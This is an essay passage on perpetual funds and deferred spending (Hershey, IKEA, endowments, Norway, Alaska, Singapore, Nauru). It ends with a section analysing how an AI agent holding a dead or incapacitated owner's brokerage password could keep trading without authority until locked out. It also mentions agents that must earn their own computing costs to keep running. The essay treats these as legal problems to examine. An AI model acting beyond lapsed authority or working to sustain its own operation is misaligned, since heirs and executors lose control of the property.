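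The board could also have loosened the limit on spending capital. In 1998 Pennsylvania let charities choose to spend between 2% and 7% of their total assets each year, regardless of what their deeds counted as income. The board only had to vote for it. One member testified in 1999 that they had settled on 3%, but they never adopted the policy. Fernandez and Keith calculate that the policy would have released an extra $166 million in 2019. The school spends roughly $90,000 a year on each child, so that would have paid for about 1,800 more children. Over twenty years the school spent an average of 2.2% of its wealth annually, while endowments and foundations typically spend 4% to 5%.

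The school's spokesperson replied that it has a single source of revenue and has to last forever. That is a reasonable argument for caution, since much of the fortune depends on one company. A boarding school also can't double in size in a year, because it needs houses and people to look after the children. But these difficulties don't explain why the school already had an embarrassing surplus in 1934.

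The managers have sometimes widened the purpose instead. In 1963 they got a court's permission to spend $50 million of unspent income on a hospital, which Ruth might have liked but some older alumni still resent. Courts later let them admit children who weren't white, then girls and children who weren't orphans. In 2020, after pressure from the state attorney general, a court approved $350 million for six preschools across Pennsylvania. The same plan put almost $900 million into an emergency reserve, enough to run the school for 2.7 years, although experts say charities usually keep a year's costs or less. So less than 30% of the surplus went to children, and the managers reclassified the rest as a reserve, which no longer counted as surplus.

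Few people can challenge the trust's governance in court. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the alumni association had no standing to sue over it, which leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general. Eakin notes in *In re Milton Hershey School* that the school's managers are also directors of the trust company, so the same people decide what the school needs and manage the fortune. They earn at least $110,000 a year. In 2016 they agreed to reforms after the attorney general's office raised allegations of wasteful spending and self-dealing (Fortune, August 2016).

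The board has also considered selling the chocolate company. In 2002 it looked for a buyer so that the trust would depend less on one business, but it gave up after local people feared for their jobs and the attorney general went to court. In 2016 it rejected a $23 billion offer from the food company Mondelez (Fortune, July 2016). A sale would have made the endowment safer but wouldn't by itself have let the school take more children, because the proceeds would still have been capital under the deed.

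### IKEA after Ingvar Kamprad

Hershey left his successors an order to run a school, whereas Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, left his an order to grow. In a 1976 statement of values, Kamprad wrote that "it is our duty to expand" so that more people could afford decent furniture. He retired in 2013 and died in 2018, and IKEA still uses the statement.

In 1982 Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, gave the company that runs most of its stores to a Dutch foundation, the INGKA Foundation. The Economist's *Flat-pack accounting*, published in 2006, valued the foundation at $36 billion or more, which would have made it the richest charity in the world. Its articles required it to manage its shares for "the continuity and growth" of IKEA, and it could sell them only to another foundation with the same aims and the same committee in charge. Its charitable purpose was innovation in architecture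 and interior design. The only beneficiary The Economist could find was a Swedish technical institute that received about $1.7 million a year, or 0.005% of the foundation's estimated value.

The company must either reinvest its profits or pay them to the foundation. It reinvested 85% of its €1.4 billion profit for 2025 and paid out 15%, according to Ingka Holding's *Annual report for Financial Year 2025* (2025). Világgazdaság (2026), a Hungarian business newspaper, reports that the following year's profit was €1.9 billion and was split the same way. Much of the increase in profit came from a deal involving three Chinese shopping centres, according to Portfolio's *Árcsökkentést jelentett be az IKEA* (2026).

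The 15% came to about €210 million in 2025, or 0.4% of the company's net worth of €48.4 billion. The foundation collected more between 1998 and 2003, an average of about €270 million a year, even though sales were less than a third as large.

Even that amount doesn't go straight to charity. The IKEA Foundation, which makes the grants, says the INGKA Foundation passes its dividends to a third body, the IMAS Foundation, which invests them "until they are needed for the charitable purpose". That condition is about as vague as Ruth's instruction to reinvest until she says otherwise. The IKEA Foundation still granted €349 million in 2024, far more than The Economist could find in 2006 and more than the 2025 dividend.

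Since Kamprad's death, the power to change this has been mainly in the hands of the board of the INGKA Foundation, the company's only shareholder. The board has five members with one vote each, and the Kamprad family may hold no more than two seats. The same five people make up the IKEA Foundation's board. In 2006, when one member left, the other four chose the replacement, and most decisions needed only a simple majority. If that is still the case, three members could presumably raise the dividend, as long as they could argue that IKEA would keep growing. Nobody outside can insist on it because, according to Ingka Group's *How we are organised*, nobody is entitled to the foundation's assets. A family that needs help from the IKEA Foundation has no right to its money, unlike the Unitarians who broke Holdeen's trusts, who were entitled to some of the income.

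The charitable purpose was easier to change than the practice of reinvesting profit. The Economist reported that nobody could amend the interior-design clause and that even a Dutch court could make only minor changes, but the IKEA Foundation now describes its work as fighting global warming. Kamprad's successors have moved a long way from his original cause, arguably for the better, but still put most of the profit back into the business.

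A second foundation, Interogo, owns the IKEA brand and the company that designs the furniture. Kamprad set it up in Liechtenstein in 1989, partly because the law there allowed a foundation whose purpose was to keep a company going. Thomsen and Theisen (2022), in *Foundation Ownership at IKEA*, explain that neither Kamprad nor his descendants could take back what he gave it. Only a judge can change the purpose, and only if it has become impossible, illegal or irrational. Interogo may give to charity but doesn't have to. In an earlier version of the study, Thomsen (2018) put donations from Interogo and its companies at about €31 million a year, a little more than 0.1% of assets of almost €30 billion. Interogo also keeps a large investment fund for emergencies, which Kamprad called the "piggy bank".

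Thomsen and Theisen credit foundation ownership with much of IKEA's success, though Interogo contributes to the research programme that supported their update. Thomsen also worries, as Kamprad might have, that so much financial wealth could make the furniture business complacent.

Not all of this is permanent deferral. Kamprad wanted to sell cheap, well-designed furniture to as many people as possible, and a student who buys a bookcase benefits today. Reinvesting in shops and lower prices serves his purpose directly, as if Ruth's fund owned hospitals and used their profits to open more. The piggy bank is harder to defend this way. So is the growth of the company's other investments, which include forests and wind farms, if the gains never reach a customer or a charity.

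### Why universities save

University trustees usually have more choice than Hershey's managers do about how much to spend, although donors restrict many gifts. Some donors encourage saving. Under the indenture that supports Duke University, trustees who disapprove of how the university is run may withhold its share of the income and add it to the capital.

The economist James Tobin gave the standard defence of endowments in 1974. He described trustees as guardians of the future against the claims of the present. He argued that they should treat every generation of students alike, and so spend only what the endowment can keep paying forever. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a fund of 100 can pay 5 a year in real terms indefinitely.

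Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, doubted in 1990 that fairness to future students could justify universities saving so much. Those students will probably be richer than today's, so fairness might favor spending more now. He thought an endowment was better used to support a university through a bad decade, or to protect professors from a donor or government that dislikes what they teach. He later joked that private universities could be mistaken for investment funds that run schools on the side. Trustees and administrators enjoy the prestige and security of a large endowment, which gives them a reason to keep one whether or not students benefit.

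If an endowment is insurance against bad times, universities should draw on it when markets fall, so what they do then is one way to compare these explanations.

Universities commonly follow a payout rule, for example 5% of the endowment's average value over three years. Because of the averaging, payouts fall more slowly than the endowment in a crash. If a fund is worth 100 for two years and then falls to 70, its average is 90, so the rule prescribes a payout of 4.5, or 6.4% of what is left. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock, Kang and Weisbenner, 2014) found that after losses universities paid out less than their own rules prescribed, but after gains they followed the rules.

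The researchers called this endowment hoarding. It fits neither insurance nor a simple wish for steady spending, which would treat gains and losses alike. It was strongest where the endowment was close to its value when the current president took office, which suggests that presidents didn't want to leave a smaller fund than they had found. It also led universities to cut staff after losses.

Trustees may have had better reasons for the cuts. Many American states used to bar charities from spending from a gift once its value had fallen below the original amount, so a crash could make some payments illegal. Trustees who feared further losses may also have been sensible to spend less. These reasons could explain much of the caution after a crash, but they don't obviously explain why the president's starting date should matter.

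### Payout rules and closing dates

In 1969 Congress decided foundations were too slow to spend. A donor got a tax deduction immediately, but the money might not reach a working charity for decades. The Tax Reform Act of that year required private foundations to pay out their income or a minimum percentage of their assets, whichever was larger. Since 1981 the requirement has been 5% of assets a year, and a foundation that pays less owes a tax on the shortfall.

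Some trustees looked for a way around the Act. Walter Hering had set up a trust in 1924 to run a convalescent home, but his trustees had given up on that idea. According to the Pennsylvania judge Klein, they decided to pass the trust's income to a community foundation that the Act didn't cover, because they thought this gave Hering's charitable purposes the best chance of "perpetual existence".

Foundations can also meet the 5% requirement without spending all of it on charitable work, because reasonable office costs count, as do gifts to donor-advised funds. These funds are accounts from which donors recommend grants later, with no legal deadline, though they often pay out faster than foundations. Bridgespan (2024) cites a median payout of 9% a year for them, while only 11% of private foundations in one survey reported paying more than 9% in 2023. The comparison is rough because many accounts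 may pay nothing even when the median is 9%, and donors often top up an account and empty it again. Still, some foundations may treat the legal minimum as the right amount.

A percentage rule won't necessarily shrink a fund either. Ruth's could comply every year and still grow quickly.

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune from the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, ordered his foundation to spend everything within 25 years of his death. In a 1929 article he argued, much as Turgot had, that nobody can foresee what later generations will need. One of his examples was a St Louis fund for settlers travelling west, which no longer had any settlers to help. He added that later generations would have their own donors to pay for their needs. His foundation helped to build about 5,000 schools for black children in the American South, and it closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died.

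Bill Gates has moved towards the same view. Under its first charter, his foundation was to close several decades after its founders died. In May 2025 he moved the closing date up to December 31, 2045, and expected the foundation to spend about $200 billion by then. A fixed date is a much clearer release condition than one that depends on when the founders die. But Gates has already changed the timing once, and unless the foundation makes the new date binding, someone with the same authority could postpone it.

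The Giving Pledge, which Gates launched in 2010 with Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett, is looser. Lutz (2025) describes it as a public commitment by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. A signer can keep this promise by giving the money to a foundation that spends 5% a year. Chuck Collins, who gave away his own inheritance in 1986, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he would rather see donors address urgent problems while alive than create "Godzilla foundations". The Institute for Policy Studies proposes a stricter pledge named after Chuck Feeney, who gave away more than $8 billion over two decades.

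Warren Buffett's investments had grown so fast for so long that he once thought people like him should wait and fund the giving to be done in twenty years' time, leaving today's giving to people whose money grew more slowly. He expected his wife, Susan, to outlive him and give the fortune away, but she died in 2004. Two years later, aged 75, he began giving away shares every year, mostly to the Gates Foundation, and required it to spend each gift promptly instead of adding it to its endowment.

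Buffett's plans changed again as he and his children grew older. In 2024 he said that his gifts to the Gates Foundation would end at his death, and that his three children would have to agree on how to give away what was left. In November 2025, when he was 95 and they were between 67 and 72, he announced that he would give more to their foundations while he was alive. He sped up his giving because of their ages and his own, not because his rate of return had changed. He wanted to make it more likely that his children could distribute nearly everything before substitute trustees replaced them, since he trusted their judgment and had no idea who might come after the substitutes.

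### Waiting on purpose

Some philanthropists think most donors spend too soon. Philip Trammell has developed the case for a patient philanthropist, who cares as much about people in a hundred years as about people now. Most savers prefer to have things sooner, so borrowers have to pay them to wait. A donor who doesn't mind waiting collects the same payment without giving up anything she values. Less patient donors and governments will meanwhile spend on today's needs, so she can build up money for the needs they will neglect later.

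This is Buffett's old argument, but it requires only a decent return and a donor who is more patient than the market, not his talent for picking investments. The donor should still spend whenever she finds an opportunity better than the ones she expects later, and a risk of losing the fund is a reason to spend a larger share each year.

Whether patience pays depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose the fund earns 5% a year after inflation and its purpose is to give cash to poor people. As they get richer, each dollar helps them less. If their incomes grow by 3% a year and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, waiting a year multiplies the good the fund can do by 1.05 / 1.03, or about 1.02. Now add a 2% yearly chance that somebody seizes the fund or diverts it to another purpose:

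1.05 × 0.98 / 1.03 = 0.999

The advantage of waiting has disappeared. A 7% return would restore it, and faster growth in poor countries would turn it into a loss. All these figures are invented, but small disagreements about any of them can determine whether a donor should wait.

Founders Pledge is a charity whose members promise to give away part of what they make from their businesses. It judged that investing money for ten years before giving it away would do more good than giving at once in about 70% of cases, mainly because money in the stock market typically doubles in a decade, before inflation. Of the factors it considered, it thought value drift and loss of the money mattered least, because a well-designed fund could mostly avoid them. In 2021 it launched a Patient Philanthropy Fund based on this approach.

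That judgment about risk is defensible over ten years. Even with a 2% yearly risk of losing its money or its purpose, a fund has about an 82% chance of keeping both for a decade, and doubling makes up for much of the risk. Over a century the chance falls to 13%. Good design may well lower the yearly risk, but the cash waqfs of Bursa, which had sacred status and courts to protect them, still disappeared at a rate of up to 1.6% a year. That figure excludes waqfs that survived while their trustees borrowed the money.

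Founders Pledge's main safeguards are to separate such a fund legally from the charity that created it and to bind it to give only to charitable causes. These would keep a bankrupt sponsor from taking the money and a dishonest manager from spending it on personal luxuries, but an honest manager could still put off giving every year in the belief that next year's opportunities will probably be better.

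## Norway, Alaska, Singapore and Nauru: public funds with rules for spending

Governments that save for future citizens can have equally honest reasons to keep waiting, but they also have voters who want the money now. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments owned by a state. Many hold the proceeds of oil or minerals, which a country can sell only once. Norway, Alaska and Singapore limit how much of their funds the government can normally spend each year. The Pacific island of Nauru also saved for when its phosphate ran out, but it lost most of the money.

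### What Norway takes out

Norway created its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The fund's official name is the Government Pension Fund Global, although no pensioner has a legal claim on it. The state puts its net income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests abroad. Parliament then takes out enough each year to cover the gap between the state's spending and its other revenue.

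In 2001 the government and parliament agreed on a guideline for the size of this gap. Over time, the state should spend the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation), which they assumed would be 4% a year. In 2017 the government cut the assumption to 3%, starting with the 2018 budget. If the assumption is right, the fund can pay out forever without losing purchasing power.

In the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, the finance ministry expected net petroleum income of 521 billion kroner and a gap of 452 billion. It would put the income into the fund and take out enough to cover the gap, adding a net 69 billion before investment returns. The ministry compares spending with the guideline using an adjusted gap that excludes temporary effects. For 2026 this was higher, at 579 billion, mainly because it excluded extra revenue that a change in tax collection would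 bring in that year only.

| Year | Adjusted spending from the fund | Share of the fund | Share of state spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 410 billion kroner | 2.6% | 21.5% |
| 2025 | 534 billion | 2.7% | 25.8% |
| 2026 (proposal) | 579 billion | 2.8% | 26.8% |

The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* later lowered the shares of the fund to 2.6% for 2025 and 2.7% for 2026.

The ministry keeps spending below 3% so that it can spend more in a recession, as Norway did during the pandemic in 2020, and cut spending gradually if the fund's value falls. It estimates that if it spends 2.7% in normal years, spending will average 3% over time.

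The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). If it starts 2027 at that value, the guideline permits

0.03 × 22,014 = 660 billion kroner,

or about 118,000 kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The old 4% assumption would have permitted 881 billion. The government proposed 608 billion for 2027, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports. Four parties then agreed on 615.8 billion, which is 2.8% of the September value and about 45 billion below the limit.

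Hospitals would get an extra billion kroner under that agreement. Moja Norwegia's *Budget 2027* (2026) also lists cheaper kindergartens, and dental treatment for people over 75 at a quarter of the usual price. On December 1, six days before the vote, the four parties still lacked a majority.

Norway also keeps saving. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* reports that the state put over 300 billion kroner more into the fund in 2025 than it took out. When war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in 2026, the government raised its forecast of that year's petroleum revenue from 557 billion to 721 billion kroner. According to Income Magazine's *Norvegia*, it wanted to put the windfall in the fund. Under the 3% spending rule, an extra 164 billion raises permitted spending by only about 5 billion a year, so one year of high oil revenue barely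 affects the next budget.

The investments have also returned more than the guideline assumes, averaging roughly 4% a year after inflation since 1998. A cautious estimate of the return is therefore another way to accumulate, and nobody has to decide to keep the extra money because it never counts as available to spend.

### Whether Norway has become too rich

In January 2025 the economist Martin Bech Holte published a book arguing that Norway had become too rich. His literary agency, Stilton, reports that its print run reached 53,000 copies in eight weeks (*The country that got too rich*, 2025). Holte argues that the state is overflowing with money while growth has stagnated and many people feel worse off. He also thinks oil wealth has made Norwegians less interested in private owners who risk their own capital (NHH, *Government wealth can weaken private effort*, 2025).

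Norway had plenty of examples of waste to argue about before its September 2025 election. The Irish Times' *The country that got too rich?* (2025) cites a ship tunnel that could cost $700 million, a partial renovation of parliament that went six times over budget, and a faulty IT system for a regional health service that cost more than $400 million.

These projects show that Norway can waste money, but countries without an oil fund also build expensive tunnels and bad IT systems, so it is hard to know how much of the waste comes from the fund. Øystein Olsen, a former governor of the central bank, has co-written a book that OMFIF's *Is Norway too rich for its own good?* describes as a counterargument to Bech Holte's.

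Jens Stoltenberg, who was prime minister when Norway adopted the guideline and is now finance minister, defended it in August 2026. He wrote that it had always been a rule for spending money, never a rule against spending it, and that the aim should be to maximise the welfare of Norwegians rather than the wealth of the state. In the newspaper editorial *Må komme alle til gode*, Skurdal (2026) agreed with him and wrote approvingly that voters decide together what the money is for.

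A percentage rule doesn't keep spending steady when the fund grows quickly. Norway's spending from its fund rose by about 32% after inflation between 2024 and the 2026 budget proposal, although the percentage withdrawn hardly changed. The IMF (2025) credits the system with turning oil revenue into lasting wealth. It also concluded that changing the 3% rule would only partly address its concerns about inefficient spending and a budget that can add to booms.

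Norway also can't spend much more at home without pushing up wages and prices. In 2024 the fund was worth about 490% of the annual output of the economy outside oil and shipping. If the state hires more nurses and builders while unemployment is low, it mostly bids workers away from other employers. Henrik Asheim, deputy leader of the Conservatives, warned that the four-party agreement could raise interest rates. FriFagbevegelse's *Høyre mener budsjettavtalen øker faren for en ny renteøkning* (2026) reports that he cited a calculation by the national statistics office, in which a permanent 10 billion kroner for public hiring could add about half a percentage point to interest rates. The chief economist at the bank Nordea thought this agreement would have a quite marginal effect.

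The dispute was over 7.4 billion kroner that the parties had added to the government's proposal for 2027, or about 0.03% of the fund's value. The fund lost 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, which on its own lowered the 3% limit by 20 billion.

Norway also has budget problems, despite its huge fund. Skard (2026), in *Vi er feite, og slankekuren starter snart*, warns that spending will soon have to be tightened. The finance ministry now projects a gap of 8 billion kroner for 2028–2030, partly because of support for Ukraine and an ageing population. The state could easily cover this from the fund, so the gap exists only because politicians intend to respect the limit on spending from it.

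### Alaska's protected principal

Voters put the Alaska Permanent Fund into the state constitution in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties goes into the principal, which the state may invest but never spend. The profits go into a separate earnings reserve account, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote.

Since 1982 Alaska has used some of its fund's earnings to pay nearly every resident an annual dividend. Governor Jay Hammond supported the dividend partly because he thought people would defend a fund that paid them personally. Voters did defend it in a 1999 advisory vote, when about 83% opposed using some of the earnings to pay for government.

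For decades Alaska set the dividend by a formula based on the fund's profits over five years. But the state has no income tax or general sales tax, so it ran short of money when oil prices fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto. It ruled that the formula didn't oblige the state to pay, so the state had to weigh the dividend against its other spending in each year's budget.

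In 2018 Alaska's legislature limited the total annual withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average market value over the first five of the previous six years. The limit was slightly higher for the rule's first three years. The averaging softens the effect of a market crash on the budget, as it does for university endowments. The rule doesn't say how much of the withdrawal should go to dividends and how much to schools, roads and police, so lawmakers argue about that every year. The old dividend formula is still in state law. In 2025 it would have produced a dividend of about $3,800 and used roughly two thirds of the withdrawal, but the state paid $1,000.

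With two accounts, the state can run out of money it is allowed to spend while most of the fund remains. Suppose the principal holds 70 and the earnings account 10, and the state takes out 4 a year. If the investments make no profit for three years, the earnings account runs out during the third year, and lawmakers can't spend any of the 70. The fund's trustees worry about this, and have asked the state to merge the accounts and add a 5% limit on withdrawals to the constitution.

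Alaska's lawmakers can also lock money up much more easily than they can release it. In 2019 and again in 2021, they moved an extra $4 billion from the earnings account to the principal, which took an ordinary vote and the governor's consent. To get it back, they would have to amend the constitution. A legislature that is cautious for one year can therefore bind all its successors, even if most of them disagree.

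### Singapore's second key

Singapore, which has no oil, built its reserves from budget surpluses, land sales and investment returns. Successive governments worried that a later one might spend them all to win an election. In 1991 Parliament changed the constitution so that voters elect the president and the government needs the president's approval to draw on past reserves. Singaporeans call this power the second key. The president's role is otherwise largely ceremonial.

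Singapore's past reserves are whatever governments saved before the current term. A government can freely spend a surplus from its own term, but anything left at the next election becomes part of the past reserves. As in Alaska, saving happens by default and spending the savings needs special permission.

Singapore's government doesn't need permission to spend part of the investment returns. Since 2009 it has been allowed to spend up to half of the long-term expected real return on most of the reserves, and in 2015 Parliament extended this to Temasek, the state's investment company. The money pays for about a fifth of the budget. Singapore doesn't publish the full size of its reserves, but the limit lets them grow. If the expected return is 4% after inflation and the government spends the full 2% allowed, the reserves double in real terms in about 35 years without new deposits.

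In 2009, during the financial crisis, Singapore's president approved a withdrawal of S$4.9 billion in capital from the reserves. The government used about S$4 billion and later put it back. During the pandemic, it withdrew about S$40 billion over three years, again with presidential approval. Singapore therefore does spend its capital in emergencies, and the request and approval take weeks.

Singapore's president needs to know what the reserves contain, though. Ong Teng Cheong, the first president elected by voters, asked for a list of the state's physical assets. He said officials told him it would take 56 man-years to produce.

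### How Nauru lost its trusts

Nauru is an island of 21 square kilometres with about 12,000 people. Foreign companies and governments mined its phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser, for most of the twentieth century. Nauru became independent in 1968 and took over the mines in 1970. For some years it was one of the richest countries per person in the world.

Nauru put part of its phosphate income into trusts because the phosphate would run out. The trusts were meant to support later generations, pay landowners, provide housing and repair the mined land, which covered most of the island. The Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, which managed them, bought hotels and office buildings abroad, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne. Around 1990 it held more than A$1 billion by most estimates, or over A$100,000 for each Nauruan.

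Nauru's governments kept spending more than they earned as the phosphate income fell. They ran a national airline with far more seats than the island needed, charged no income tax, and borrowed against the trusts to cover the deficits. The trusts also lost money to bad investments and fraud. In the early 1990s the trust lost millions of dollars to swindlers selling worthless bank documents, though it recovered some of the money. In 1993 Nauru paid for a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed after about five weeks.

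By 2004 Nauru couldn't repay its loans, and receivers acting for the lenders took over the Melbourne tower and other property. Nobody can say exactly how much each mistake cost, because the trusts published few reliable accounts. Most of the phosphate was also gone, so the country had no income to start again with.

Nauru's trusts ran out of money, so the deferral wasn't permanent. Some of the money benefited Nauruans through housing, payments to landowners and cheap flights. But the later generations who were meant to receive the rest inherited debts and an island that is mostly bare rock.

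In 2015 Nauru started a new trust fund with money from Australia and other donors. The donors help oversee it, and it isn't supposed to pay anything out before 2033.

### Who can change the rules

| Fund | Limit on spending | Who can spend more | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Expected real return, now 3% | A majority in parliament | In the next budget or mid-year revision |
| Alaska, earnings | 5% of average value | A majority in the legislature, with the governor | Within one session |
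| Alaska, principal | No spending at all | Two thirds of each chamber, then the voters | After the next general election |
| Singapore | Half the expected real return | The government, with the president | Within weeks |
| Nauru's old trusts | No limit that held | The government | Almost immediately |

Changing Singapore's spending rule, rather than exceeding it once, requires a two-thirds majority in Parliament. The ruling party has had that majority since independence.

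The Norwegian guideline is the easiest of the surviving rules to break, since no law makes parliament follow it. Yet the main parties still keep to it after a quarter of a century, while Alaska's lawmakers now ignore their dividend formula even though it is law. So a rule's legal strength seems to matter less than whether the people in power would face consequences for breaking it. Norwegians can look up the fund's value at any time and newspapers report every change in the percentage, so a government that broke the rule would have to defend itself. Nauruans had little chance to notice what was happening to their fund.

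Four cases can't establish this, though. Norway had stable parties, honest officials and a good tax system before it found oil, and might have managed its money sensibly under almost any rule.

### What a payout rule changes

American foundations have to pay out a fixed percentage, but Norway's percentage depends on what the fund can expect to earn. If Ruth copied the Norwegian rule, she would spend all of her 30% growth on hospitals every year, assuming no inflation. Her fund would stay at 100, and a rival who spent nothing would soon be far richer. Norway can accept that because it isn't trying to stay ahead of other investors.

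But Ruth would never spend the original 100, and it may seem that she has only found a more pleasant way to defer it forever. To see why that isn't quite right, take a public fund of 100 that earns 3% a year after inflation and pays out 3 at the end of each year. It still holds 100 after a century, and by then people have received 300. If their time preference is also 3%, the endless payments are worth

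3 / 0.03 = 100

today, exactly as much as spending everything at once. Nobody needs to spend the capital for people to get its full value.

A smaller payout gives the same result. If the fund pays out 1.5% of its value each year, the payments start at 1.5 and grow by 1.5% a year, so their present value is 1.5 / (0.03 − 0.015), or 100. When the return equals the time preference, every payout rate above zero gives 100, while a rate of zero gives nothing. By this measure, any regular payout prevents permanent deferral.

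But the rate determines how long people wait, and a fund can lose whatever it hasn't yet paid out. The next table shows how many years pass before people have received half the total value, and what the payments are worth today if there is also a 1% chance each year of losing the fund for good.

| Yearly payout | Years until half the value arrives | Value today with a 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
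| 3% | 23 | 74 |
| 1.5% | 47 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 714 | 9 |
| 0% | Never | 0 |

A payout of 0.1%, roughly what the foundation that owns the IKEA brand gives away, is therefore close to no payout. Norway's and Singapore's rates are high enough for most of the value to reach people within a few generations. This calculation assumes that people value later benefits less than earlier ones. If they don't, endless payments add up to infinity at any rate above zero, so comparing the totals doesn't show which rule is better.

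### Saving for people who aren't born yet

Defenders of public funds can also argue that a fund for future citizens serves its purpose partly by continuing to exist, unlike money saved for hospitals, which must eventually be spent on building them. The IMF describes fairness between generations as an aim of the Norwegian system. On this view, the oil belonged to Norwegians of every century, and the generation that extracted it had no right to consume it all. That generation exchanged the oil for shares and bonds, and each generation takes the income and passes on the rest. If the fund still holds its capital in 2126, it will be doing what its founders intended, because the people alive then are among those it is meant to benefit.

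This seems right as a defence of spending only the return, but it is a much weaker defence of spending less than that, because there will always be another generation. A government that paid out nothing could say every year that it was saving for later citizens, and each year's citizens would have no better claim to the money than those before them. Hansmann's point about richer future students applies to citizens too, and might even be a reason to spend some of the capital now.

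Norway's pension fund is already worth far more than the pension rights Norwegians have built up. The finance ministry valued those rights at about 11,500 billion kroner at the start of 2026, when it expected the fund to hold 20,500 billion. Those figures don't include pensions people have yet to earn or the cost of caring for them in old age, so the difference isn't simply spare money. But it would be difficult to say how much would be enough for Norway, and the guideline doesn't require anyone to set an amount.

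Singapore's policy is harder to justify because its spending limit makes the reserves grow even if the country never saves another dollar from its budget. Its leaders argue that a small state without natural resources needs more protection as its economy grows and potential crises become more expensive. The pandemic partly supports this argument, since Singapore had to find S$40 billion at short notice. But Singaporeans can't judge whether they have enough protection without knowing how large the reserves are.

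The people these funds save for can't vote or sue. Norwegians alive today could vote out a parliament that stopped spending from the fund and saved everything, but Norwegians born in 2050 could do nothing about one that spent the whole fund over the next ten years.

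## AI agents that carry on after their owner dies or loses capacity

A public fund may save for people who haven't been born yet, while a private fund may keep investing after its owner has died. Suppose Ruth's AI has the password to her brokerage account, trades shares every day, and has orders to reinvest everything until she tells it otherwise. If she dies suddenly, she can no longer change those orders.

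People already give software this kind of access, usually with less money at stake. *Young Founders Are Using AI Agents to Run Their Entire Lives* (Small, 2026) describes an 18-year-old whose agent runs around the clock on his laptop and can use his banking information.

### When the authority ends

On Tuesday the AI buys shares as usual. If a human agent had bought them, the purchase would probably stand. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out rules that American courts often follow. Under these rules, the owner's death ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. Under an older, harsher rule, described in Chest of Books' *By Death Of Principal*, the authority ended at death even if nobody knew, unless the agent had an interest of his own in the property. The modern rules also protect the broker, who can rely on the agent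 for as long as it is reasonable to believe that the agent still acts for Ruth.

On Friday a message of condolence on Ruth's death reaches her inbox, which the AI also manages. A human agent who read it would have notice that she had died and would have to stop acting for her. Ordinary agency law therefore works against putting off consumption forever, because Ruth's order lapses and her property goes to whoever inherits it.

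Suppose she has a severe stroke instead. Her agent's authority then ends once he has notice that she has permanently lost the capacity to decide, or that a court has found her incapable. But she can keep it in force by signing a document beforehand called a durable power of attorney. People usually sign one so that a relative can pay their bills. Under an Ohio statute reproduced in Trellis' *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, an agent's authority doesn't lapse just because time has passed, unless the document provides otherwise.

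A durable power of attorney ends at death. Until then, it could keep Ruth's instruction to "reinvest everything" in force for ten years or more while she is alive but can't tell anybody to start building the hospitals. Her heirs have no claim yet, and a court could appoint a guardian only if somebody asked for one. So for money in an ordinary account, incapacity may be more likely than death to keep the hospitals from being built.

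Another of the Institute's rules could help. It ends an agent's authority when circumstances change so much that he should realise the owner would no longer agree to what he is doing. An intent-aligned AI might apply this rule rather well, since it tries to work out what Ruth wants. But after her stroke, she couldn't correct the AI if it guessed wrong.

### Rules for people, applied to software

All of these rules define an agent as a person. The legal scholar Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook that a computer program can't be one, even when it acts as a go-between. In law, Ruth's AI is closer to an automatic bank payment than to a human steward. While she is alive, its trades are arguably her own acts, done with a tool. After her death, it is much less clear whose acts Tuesday's trades are.

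Even if legislators treated software as an agent, the rules of agency would still suit it poorly. If forty copies of the AI share the work and one reads a message of condolence, it is unclear whether the other thirty-nine have legal notice of Ruth's death. Her heirs could sue a human agent who kept trading after learning she had died, but the software has no assets for them to recover.

A human agent's authority also ends when the agent dies, so no appointment of one person can last much longer than a lifetime. Software has no such limit, since engineers could replace Ruth's AI piece by piece for a century. Nobody could easily identify the update at which it stopped being the agent she appointed.

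An AI that loses its authority to trade still has the password, so it can go on placing orders until somebody locks it out.

### What the executor can reach

That job falls to Ruth's executor, the person who settles her estate. Once the executor shows the broker a death certificate and proof of appointment, the broker will normally freeze the account and later move the shares into the estate's name. For an ordinary brokerage account, this would probably end the accumulation within weeks or months.

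Assets that the executor doesn't know about are harder to deal with. If the AI also holds cryptocurrency, nobody can move it without the secret key, and there may be no company the executor can ask for help.

Ruth's files may be even harder to access. Most American states have adopted a uniform law on access to a dead person's digital accounts. If Ruth used a provider's own tool to choose who gets access, that choice comes first, followed by her will and then the provider's terms of service. The executor generally can't read Ruth's messages unless she agreed to it.

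Providers' terms commonly forbid customers from transferring their accounts. Under Apple's long-standing iCloud terms, a customer's rights end at death unless the law requires otherwise, although customers can now name a contact who may ask for their data. Google lets customers choose people to notify once an account has been inactive for between three and eighteen months. An AI that keeps using Ruth's account could prevent that period from starting.

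The executor may therefore recover the shares but not the conversation in which Ruth said they were for hospitals. If her will doesn't mention hospitals either, her heirs can spend the money as they like.

An agent on rented computers also stops when nobody pays the bill. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, a Swedish news report from autumn 2026, describes a platform called iLands where agents have to earn the money for their own computing. By September, 173 of them had run out of money and stopped. One offered an American local newspaper a 700-word article for $75, and had enough money left for five more days. Ruth's AI wouldn't have this problem if it could pay for its computing out of $100 million.

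### Owners that can't die

If Ruth wants the accumulation to continue after her death, she has to leave the money to something that won't die with her.

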